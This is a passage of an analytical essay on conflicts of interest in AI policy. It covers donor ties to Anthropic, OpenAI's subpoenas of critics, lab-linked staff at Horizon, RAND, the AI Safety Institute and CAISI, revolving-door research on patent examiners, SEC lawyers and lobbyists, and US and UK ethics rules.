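Erickson's Townhall column says that Moskovitz "led Anthropic's Series A", meaning its first funding round. Anthropic's own announcement of May 2021 names Tallinn as the lead investor and lists Moskovitz among several other participants. The error is small, but it makes the story neater. It turns the man who pays for most AI safety work into the man who launched Anthropic, when the company in fact had two such backers whose fortunes, funds and grantees differ. (The NDTV Profit article on Tallinn gets the lead investor right but says that Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, while the announcement names him personally.)

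The column also concludes that "the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated". That is true of Tallinn and of Moskovitz's foundation, but they are not the only owners. Google held 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents reported in March 2025, which is many times Forbes's upper bound for Moskovitz's stake. Google opposed SB 1047 and spends more on lobbying than Anthropic does. The column's reasoning would therefore also show that the people who own Anthropic pay to stop it from being regulated, so the conclusion depends on which shareholder one chooses to follow.

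If a donor's investments discredit a cause, that objection also applies to Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz, one of its donors, makes money when the AI start-ups in its portfolio grow, and Brockman, another donor, helps to run OpenAI. Both stand to profit directly rather than through a foundation. A donor's financial interest does not prove that the policy the donor supports is a bad idea, whether that policy is light regulation, as here, or strict regulation, as in Moskovitz's case.

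### The claims about Jacob Coxon

Sacks's suggestion that someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation relies on the same sort of tracing. Erickson's column offers three details besides the timing of the Wall Street Journal's story and the early shares by groups with links to Tallinn. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for at most four months. He took a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. In Parker Thayer's sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted his announcement, 76% were foreign.

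The last figure is not suspicious by itself, because most X users live outside the United States and a post with 165 million views would have a largely foreign audience anyway. Thayer would need to show that the share was unusually high for a post of that size, or that the accounts were fake. The scholarship shows that Coxon was already in a community that worries about AI, which makes the way he resigned less surprising, but it isn't evidence that a donor told him to do it four years later.

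Coxon's short stay at Anthropic could mean that he arrived intending to leave, or that what he saw quickly horrified him. Anthropic also had little reason to plot an attack by one of its own researchers when it was about to sell shares to the public. Messages between Coxon and someone at Anthropic or one of its donors would change this assessment, but neither Sacks nor Erickson has produced any.

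### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI could seek messages of that kind through subpoenas, which are court-backed demands for documents. While fighting a lawsuit brought by its co-founder Elon Musk, the company suspected that he was behind some of the nonprofits that criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas.

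OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin and his organisation, Encode. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served the subpoena at his home, and that OpenAI demanded his private communications about SB 53, a bill it was lobbying on. The head of The Midas Project, another small group, said that OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist and congressional office he had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Both men denied that Elon Musk funded them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had intervened on Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for this and whether Encode and Musk were working together.

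The question about Musk was fair, since a rival who secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI would have been relevant to the case. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill that had nothing to do with Musk's claims. A small nonprofit that receives such a demand has to pay a lawyer, and legislators and former employees may stop talking to it if they think a lab could read what they write. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that his employer's conduct "doesn't seem great".

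## Government jobs filled from labs and safety groups

A foundation that funds AI safety research has also paid people who work in government. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical skills and, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, helps them find one- or two-year placements.

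### Horizon's fellows in Congress

Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. By autumn 2023, Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader's plans for AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who, with Senator Josh Hawley, was proposing licences for advanced AI.

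A fellow can draft a bill and brief the senator who votes on it. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the connection to Open Philanthropy and the labs.

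Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. But Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though they did not need to hold any particular worldview. Such an advertisement can attract like-minded people even if the programme rejects nobody for disagreeing.

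Blumenthal's licensing plan is the most obvious policy that a fellow might have influenced, but his spokesperson would not say whether the fellow in his office was working on it. The idea could also have come from Altman, who proposed licences in May 2023 to the subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed licensing a month later because it "looks like picking winners", so a fellow who promoted it would have been working against Anthropic's stated position at the time. The other offices described duties further from the labs' interests. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow, whom the committee later hired, had worked largely on a law about chip manufacturing and science funding.

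Horizon has competitors with more direct commercial backing. The American Association for the Advancement of Science placed AI fellows in Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Stretton's objection to Horizon applies at least as strongly to that programme.

### Fellowships, loans and salaried posts

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay fellows in both Congress and the federal agencies. The act's main user is the executive branch, which borrows specialists from universities and nonprofits. Senators' offices take outside fellows under the Senate's own ethics rules. Which rules apply affects who pays the fellow and what counts as a conflict of interest.

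| | Donor-paid fellow in Congress | Specialist on loan to an agency | Salaried official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A nonprofit, with its donors' money | The home institution, often with government reimbursement | The government |
| Conflict rules | Those of the House or Senate | Federal conflict law, which also counts the home institution's finances | Federal conflict law |
| Usual length | One or two years | Up to two years, or four with an extension | No fixed end |
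| Likely next job | Unsettled | Back at the home institution | Often the same agency |

Federal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from working on matters that would affect the finances of an outside organisation that still employs them, but it does not cover the finances of that organisation's donors. An official on leave from a research centre may therefore work on AI policy even if the centre depends on money from someone who has invested in an AI lab.

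Fellows and salaried officials also have different incentives. An official depends on her agency for promotion, while a fellow knows from the start that the placement will end and that the fellowship's contacts may lead to the next job. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page recommending Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. This is meant as praise, but a critic could read it as evidence of a lasting network. A donor can also influence an office without instructing anyone. A senator who gets a free specialist in catastrophic risk will probably spend more time on that subject than one who must pay for a specialist from a fixed budget.

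Ben Buchanan worked in the White House on loan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes government papers on the move. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he served in the White House, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for his work there.

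Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. He told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledges that his ties do not show that donors dictated his views. The timing is also evidence against the idea that the funding was meant to help Anthropic, since Open Philanthropy made its first grant of $55 million before CSET opened in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. Many officials with no connection to AI safety groups also wanted to keep the chips from China, so it is hard to say what difference Buchanan's background made.

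The practice did not begin with effective altruism. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid a member of the White House science office who later became the office's chief of staff. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies at the time.

Senator Ted Cruz cited Schmidt and Moskovitz in July 2024, when he asked federal agencies for lists of their borrowed staff. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy from inside the government. His examples involved wealthy individuals paying for staff, so they support a narrower claim about donors. His complaint about the records was better supported. Citing a 2022 study by Congress's auditors, he noted that agencies don't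 have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office. Nobody can therefore look up how many officials working on AI came on loan, or from where.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

The case of RAND, a large think tank that advises the government, comes closer to a documented effect on a decision. Jason Matheny, its chief executive, had founded CSET and worked in the Biden White House. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion on AI and biosecurity work. That September he became one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. RAND said that it had reviewed the seat for conflicts and that he had no financial interest.

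RAND staff were also promoting licensing for advanced AI. Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there who had worked with Matheny in the White House, wrote a detailed licensing proposal in April 2023. He said in an email that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Bordelon that he asked for this because the proposal was not final.

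President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarises a second Politico article, from that December, which reported that RAND had helped write the order. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz wrote that Politico had found that RAND staff supplied "substantial" drafts, especially for section 4. That section required NIST to develop safety standards and companies to report on the training and testing of their most powerful models. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and later said that Matheny personally had no role.

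The drafts are much better evidence than a shared donor, because they link RAND's staff to the text of a federal order. Cruz also says that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September. This adds little, because people who help write an order can be expected to recommend the same things in public. The order also left out licensing, which both Alstott and Matheny had wanted, so the White House did not simply accept RAND's programme. Something like section 4 might have appeared without RAND, since the leading labs had promised the White House in July to test their models before release and share information about risks.

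To show capture by the labs, Cruz would need evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI asked RAND for provisions that served them at the public's expense. His September 2024 letter lists ties instead, and one was out of date. It called Matheny a current trustee of Anthropic's trust, but Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended any advantage it gave anyone.

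Republicans and Democrats both criticised RAND's relationship with NIST. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee complained that NIST was planning research grants for its new AI Safety Institute without announcing a competition. RAND was a possible recipient, according to VentureBeat. An open competition could easily have shown that RAND was the best candidate. Open Philanthropy kept supporting RAND and later gave it $2.5 million, part of which Matheny used for a training programme in technology policy.

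### Paul Christiano at the AI Safety Institute

In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the institute. His official NIST profile, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), says he would design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and give guidance on reducing the risks. He was a federal employee. The institute tested models under voluntary agreements, so he could not stop a release.

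His ties to the labs were closer than those of any Horizon fellow. The profile mentions that he had run a team at OpenAI and started the testing group that became METR. It does not mention that he had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so readers would not learn of the formal conflict that ended when he left. Anthropic says he gave up the role that same month to join the institute. The profile also does not list any matters from which he had to recuse himself.

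About a month before Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign because they feared his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources, without saying whether they worked at NIST. One alleged that officials had rushed the hiring through. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the work on biological, chemical and nuclear dangers that Biden's order required, but he also understood why measurement scientists might be uneasy about an agency known for precise standards taking on hypothetical risks. That disagreement is about what NIST should study, and it would have arisen with a different safety researcher in the post.

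Nobody has traced a favourable test result to Christiano's past, and it would be hard to do so from the institute's early work. Its first two published pre-release tests, run with its British counterpart in late 2024, covered one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. He had ties to both companies, so there was no lab without such ties to compare them with.

In his letter to the science foundation, Cruz wrongly called Christiano the head of the institute. Elizabeth Kelly was its director, and Christiano led the technical work on safety. The mistake matters for judging Christiano's influence, because the director had authority over the institute's agreements with the labs.

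In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation said that he was a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, CAISI, and would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put the government job in the past tense.) The recusal is sensibly broad, since a director of one lab should not test its competitors' models either, but it excludes him from the work Raimondo hired him to do. Christiano did not sound like an advocate for the company when he wrote, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), that the AI industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

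### The search for a director in 2026

The Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI and described it as industry's primary point of contact (NIST, 2025). In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall before Burns had finished onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

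People who spoke to the press anonymously said more bluntly that the White House had pushed Burns out on a Thursday, after he started that Monday. They said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration, and some senior figures had not known about the appointment beforehand.

If that account is right, this is a rare case in which a tie to a lab changed a decision, and Burns lost his job because of it. The case partly supports the critics, because the department's first choice to run the government's testing body had come from the labs. It also shows that such an appointee can be easy to remove, since Burns was gone before he had time to favour anyone. If the department had been worried about bias, it could have kept him away from tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, though he would then have missed much of CAISI's most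 important work. The reported concern was about Anthropic alone, which suggests that the quarrel with the company mattered more than a general rule about former lab staff.

Fall came from outside the labs. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he had worked at the Energy Department, the Office of Naval Research and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. He resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean, took over while he looked for a permanent successor.

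The job may also be less powerful than the fight over it suggests. CyberScoop reports that CAISI had become an important centre for assessing threats from AI models. But an executive order of 2 June gave much of the responsibility for AI security to other parts of the government. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the order limited the Commerce Department to a consultative role in developing a classified testing process. Later that month Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If those reports are true, outsiders have lost their best way to check whether CAISI's staff treat the labs equally.

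### Investors and company executives in the Trump administration

More senior AI jobs in the same administration went to people from venture capital and AI companies. David Sacks ran AI policy from the White House while remaining an investor. His senior policy adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund Leading the Future. Scott Kupor, another partner at the firm, became director of the federal personnel office, which agencies don't have to tell about their borrowed staff. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to the labs.

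The overlap was even closer in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in 2025 while he owned xAI. In a letter published by Representative Beyer's office, members of Congress cited reports that a DOGE worker still employed at Musk's SpaceX had built an AI assistant for the team on xAI's Grok model. The lawmakers called this a conflict of interest and warned that Musk could profit from access to government data. Their letter describes the choice of a tool for staff, not a rule that favours xAI, but the worker had divided loyalties in a way that a Horizon fellow usually doesn't.

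Reporters have also linked people with investments or companies at stake to Trump's decision in May 2026 to back away from signing an executive order on AI. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played a key role in lobbying him against it. Sacks had left his White House job by then. Trump signed the June order on AI security less than two weeks later, so the lobbying may have changed the order's contents or only delayed it. Comparing the two texts would show which. Even if Sacks had weakened the order, he could answer that the stricter version would have harmed the public, and his critics would have to answer that argument too.

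### London and Brussels

In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair its first AI safety body, a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million to spend. He had co-founded the venture capital firm Plural and invested in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic. That April he had also published an essay in the Financial Times calling for the race towards "God-like AI" to slow down. The government said it had agreed measures with him to manage his conflicts of interest. Selling his Anthropic shares would deal with the most obvious conflict, but a partner in a venture fund gains when the fund's other AI companies do well, so he would also need to stay out of decisions that affected them.

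The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. Bordelon wrote in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but he gave no count of the staff. The institute tests models but has no power to regulate them. It hired senior technical staff from the labs, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered five models and identified them only by colour. This protected the companies' confidentiality, but it prevented readers from checking whether the institute had treated any lab more gently.

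The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, can fine their developers, so favouritism there would be worth more to a lab than in London or Washington. A panel of up to 60 outside scientists advises the office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The act requires the scientists to be independent of any AI provider and to declare their interests publicly.

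Other outside experts led the drafting of the office's code of practice for these models. One was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. As with loans under the American personnel act, a rule about ties to AI companies would not cover that connection. Model providers also attended separate workshops with the drafters. The Commission published successive drafts of the code, so a researcher could compare them with both groups' written requests to see which requests were adopted and kept.

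### Whether anyone else could do the work

The people who make these appointments usually argue that they have little choice. Fortune (2025) reports that when Kelly left the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, she wrote that no other group in the US government could match its technical skill. She was defending her own institute, which was facing cuts. Zwetsloot says he would prefer government offices to have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists can't overpower them, and hopes fellowships like Horizon's will become unnecessary.

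The argument is convincing for people who test models. Someone who has never trained a large model is less likely to notice that a test is too easy or that a lab has prepared its model for it, and most people who have trained one did so at a lab. The argument is weaker for people who decide the rules, because that work also needs lawyers, economists and specialists in fields such as disease or computer security, who are easier to find outside the labs. A government could hire former lab staff to run the tests and have other people make the decisions about their former employers. Fall's appointment shows that a government can find an experienced science administrator without ties to the labs, although three months in the post is too short to show how well such a person would do.

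Governments have also made the shortage worse. The Brennan Center says staff cuts have wiped out decades of in-house cybersecurity expertise at agencies that the June order relies on. An agency that dismisses its own specialists and then borrows others from donors or companies can less credibly claim that nobody else was available.

Low government pay makes hiring harder. Most American federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, and Britain's institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, while labs often offer experienced researchers $300,000 or more before shares. Low pay deters people who want to get rich, but it also favours applicants who believe strongly in the cause, who have already made money at a lab, or who expect to return to one. A researcher with valuable lab shares can afford the pay cut more easily than an academic with a mortgage, but has a larger conflict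 of interest. Higher government salaries would widen the choice of applicants, though they could hardly match what the labs pay.

How far a shortage of qualified people explains these hires depends on who else applied, which outsiders seldom know. A useful comparison would show the previous employers, salary sources and recusals of technical and policy staff at CAISI, its British counterpart and the European AI Office, along with the same information for the candidates they interviewed. A testing team with 60% of its staff from labs would look like favouritism if labs supplied 20% of the qualified applicants, but like ordinary hiring if they supplied 60%.

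The total number of borrowed staff would be much less informative. The National Science Foundation alone requested funding for 1,630 positions under the personnel act, which is mostly a routine way of bringing in university scientists. A dozen fellows in the right Senate offices could affect AI law more than all 1,630. Cruz asked the foundation for each borrowed worker's title, office, duties and agreement, but not for who funded the organisations that lent them, although that funding was the basis of his complaint.

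## Officials who join labs or hold AI investments

Someone who moves from a lab into government brings old loyalties. An official who hopes to join a lab later, or who owns shares in one, has a reason to favour it that is easier to measure than loyalty. Economists have looked for the effects of such incentives in other fields by comparing large numbers of decisions, but nobody can yet do this for AI.

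### How the incentive works

An official who might later work in industry could go easy on a company so that it will hire her, or she could be strict and thorough because employers pay well for people who know the rules and have enforced them well. Economists call the first effect rent seeking and the second the human capital effect. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether employers want someone with friends at the agency or someone with the expertise to help them pass inspections.

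Owning shares in a lab gives an official a different incentive from hoping to work there. Suppose she owns $2 million of a lab's stock and approves a rule that makes the company 1% more valuable. She gains $20,000 even if nobody at the lab has heard of her, and her shares never reward her for being strict with the lab. A job that pays $100,000 a year more than her government salary is worth much more, but she gets it only if the lab notices her. A government can also make her sell the shares before she takes office, but it can't make her give up hopes of a job.

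### Patent examiners, SEC lawyers and lobbyists

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office, whose examiners often leave to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not simply pick the easy ones from a favourite firm. Examiners who later joined a law firm granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to that firm than to others.

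An examiner might have admired a firm's work, granted its applications for that reason and later applied for a job there. Three further results make this innocent explanation less likely. Examiners were also generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which had not hired them but might have. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were recruiting heavily and weaker in recessions. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions. Chicago Booth reports that the two researchers found proof of a quid pro quo, but they claim less in the paper, which has not been peer reviewed. They note that a tacit understanding, or even a social norm, would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal.

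Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the company's chief executive.

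Lawyers who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than a middling one, was associated with 28% higher damages and about a 7% higher likelihood of each of the other two outcomes. That fits the human capital effect. Some results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study could not include cases that the SEC decided not to bring, where a lawyer could most easily do a favour. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on departures from the SEC inconclusive overall.

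deHaan and colleagues also looked at movement in the other direction. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither systematically softer nor tougher than the rest. This is mildly reassuring about governments that recruit from labs, though a court case gives an official less freedom than a new testing programme does.

A third study, *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010), measured what clients pay for connections by tracking former congressional staff who worked at lobbying firms between 1998 and 2008. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24%, compared with lobbyists whose old bosses in the same party and chamber had stayed. At the median, this came to about $182,000 a year, counting shared contracts at their full value. The drop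 appeared within six months, and revenue was still about 20% lower three years later.

Lobbyists still know how Congress works after the senator they once worked for leaves office, so the clients had evidently been paying for access. The loss of revenue reached 36% when the senator had sat on the Finance Committee, and the researchers found no effect for senators who sat on neither of the two main budget committees. Only 88 lobbyists had a former boss leave office, so the figures for single committees are based on few people. The study also has no direct evidence that clients got better laws for their money.

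### Why the results differ

The studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues measured the value of a connection after the official had left office, while the other two studies examined decisions officials made in office. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and other applicants. deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers with one another across all their cases, so a lawyer who was generally tough but lenient toward one firm would still have looked tough.

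The employers also wanted different things. A firm that defends companies against the SEC needs people who know how to win such cases, and an aggressive SEC may bring it more clients. A patent examiner who refuses an application annoys the firm that filed it, which is the possible employer. Outsiders can also see more of an SEC lawyer's work, because civil cases are heard in court and sometimes reported in newspapers, whereas patent supervisors mostly approve junior examiners' decisions without seriously checking them.

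A government employee who tests AI models has something in common with both groups. The labs need people who can find dangerous flaws, so strict testing may be the best way to impress them. But she has only a handful of possible employers, she may have to test models from all of them, and much of the work never becomes public. Favouritism seems most likely where results stay secret and the tester hopes to join the lab whose model she is testing. The lobbying study is a better guide to policy advisers, because a lab may be hiring them for their contacts.

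### American rules on leaving office

Two criminal statutes set the main American limits. Under section 208 of the federal criminal code, an official who starts negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of particular matters that would affect its finances. The section does not cover the months before, when she only hopes for an offer. Yet the patent examiners favoured firms that might have hired them as well as those that did.

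Section 207 restricts an official's contacts with the government after she leaves. She may never represent anyone else before the government on a matter between specific parties, such as a contract or lawsuit, if she played a substantial part in it. Senior officials also may not lobby their former agency for a year, and the most senior must wait two. Neither limit prevents her from joining a lab or advising colleagues there who contact the government. When Robert Khuzami, who had run enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, POGO pointed out that he could not appear before the agency for a year but could still give "behind-the-scenes" advice. The lifetime ban also does not cover general rules, so an official who designed export controls for a whole industry may lobby on them once her waiting period ends.

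### Former officials at the labs

The table lists some of the best-known moves. Most American agencies advise departing staff privately, so no published letter sets out what the former American officials may do.

| Person | Government post | Role at a lab | Limits at the time of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute, to February 2025 | Anthropic, head of beneficial deployments, from 2025 | American contact rules |
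| Tarun Chhabra | Technology and national security coordinator at Biden's National Security Council, to January 2025 | Anthropic, head of national security policy, from 2025 | American contact rules |
| Ben Buchanan | Biden's White House adviser on AI, to January 2025 | Outside adviser to Anthropic | American contact rules |
| Paul Nakasone | Director, National Security Agency, to February 2024 | OpenAI board, from June 2024 | American contact rules |
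| Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to January 2021 | Anthropic board, from February 2026 | Waiting periods over |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, to early 2018 | President of Meta, from January 2026 | Waiting periods over |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister, to July 2024 | Part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, from October 2025 | No lobbying of the British government until July 2026 |
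| George Osborne | British chancellor, to July 2016 | Head of OpenAI for Countries, from January 2026 | None |

Kelly's move to Anthropic raises the most direct question, because her institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Section 207 probably bars her for life from representing Anthropic to the government over its agreement. But the institute announced both agreements on the same day, and no public evidence suggests that she favored Anthropic. A critic would need to compare the terms of the agreements and find out when she and Anthropic first discussed a job. Her work at Anthropic is also not closely tied to regulation, since her team helps nonprofits and schools use Claude.

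Chhabra's new job is much closer to his old one. Like Buchanan, he worked on the chip restrictions that Anthropic supports. Those restrictions apply to a whole industry, so the lifetime ban does not stop either man from arguing for them. Their moves show that Anthropic and these officials agree about chips, but not which side persuaded the other or whether the prospect of a job influenced the officials.

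Anthropic is very unlikely to have hired the three Biden officials for their access to the White House, because their party had just lost it. If the lobbying study is any guide, their connections were worth much less after 20 January 2025. They still had their knowledge, and a future Democratic president might appoint their old colleagues, so Anthropic may have been thinking ahead. In the short run, the hires probably didn't help it with the Trump administration.

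Liddell's appointment fits the idea of buying access better. He joined the board while Republicans held the White House and Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. He had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, useful experience for a company about to go public. Either reason would have been enough, and the company may have had both. Liddell left office a few days before Anthropic was founded, so the hope of this particular job cannot have influenced what he did in government.

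Elon Musk left the government in May 2025 and went back to xAI, a lab he already owned. In July, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling, which suggests that xAI was not favoured in the amount, but does not show whether it would have received a contract without him.

### Sunak, Osborne and the British rules

British ministers must seek advice on any job they take within two years of leaving office. Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments gave this advice and published its letters. Sunak's roles at Anthropic and Microsoft were among the last it considered. As prime minister he had met the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and set up the taskforce that Hogarth chaired. The committee thought people might reasonably fear that hiring him would give the companies unfair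 access and influence.

It let Sunak take both jobs on conditions. His advice had to be internal and cover strategy, the economy and world affairs. Until July 2026 he could not lobby the British government for either company or advise on bids for its contracts. He also could not use privileged information from his time in office. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. The couple were already extremely rich, so the prospect of a salary is unlikely to explain anything he did in Downing Street. Critics have more reason to ask whether he will help the companies gain access to officials, which the British conditions never prevented him from doing in other countries.

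Osborne's job involves governments far more directly. OpenAI for Countries helps states to build data centres and adopt the company's products. Yet he needed nobody's permission, because he had left the Treasury more than nine years earlier. Britain's register of lobbyists would not cover him either, since it lists only consultants who lobby for outside clients and omits a company's own staff. A long gap does make it very unlikely that he favoured OpenAI in office. (The company was seven months old when he left the Treasury.)

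The British system had no legal force. If a former minister ignored the committee, it could do little more than publish a disapproving letter. The government closed the committee in October 2025 and gave its work on ministers to the prime minister's independent adviser on standards, and its work on civil servants to the Civil Service Commission. Ministers who seriously break the rules now risk losing their severance pay, which is small compared with what a technology company can offer. Even so, the British public could read the conditions set for Sunak, while Americans have nothing similar for Kelly or Chhabra.

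### When an official may keep her investments

Section 208 applies to shares as well as job offers. An official commits a crime if she takes a substantial part in a particular matter that she knows would affect her own investments, or those of her spouse, minor child or business partner. Small holdings are exempt. A "particular matter" can be a rule aimed at a single industry, but not a policy that affects many different interests. A rule for AI developers would clearly count, but a national strategy that also deals with energy, schools and the armed forces might not.

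The person who appoints an official can waive the ban in writing, after deciding that her financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. A waiver depends on the judgement of someone who already wants to employ her. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the system, can advise on the decision but cannot veto it.

The law is less strict for special government employees, whom agencies hire for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The aim was to let the government hire experts without making them give up their careers. They can keep their outside jobs, and a private employer may pay them for time they spend on government work, which would be a crime for ordinary staff. They still need a waiver to work on matters that affect their investments.

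### David Sacks's waivers

Sacks served on those terms from January 2025. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, first sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. On 5 March, according to a memo quoted by The Lever, the White House waived his remaining conflicts in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". He could therefore help write rules for the whole industry, but the waiver did not cover matters aimed at a single company in which he had a stake.

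Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged the memo's reasoning in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). According to the memo, Sacks's remaining stakes in private cryptocurrency companies made up less than 3.8% of his investments, which the White House considered too little to affect his integrity. But if he had $1 billion invested, 3.8% would be $38 million, more than most officials earn in a lifetime. Warren asked for the total value of his investments because his disclosure form was not public. She also asked what the ethics office had advised, since the memo said only that the White House had consulted it. Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier.

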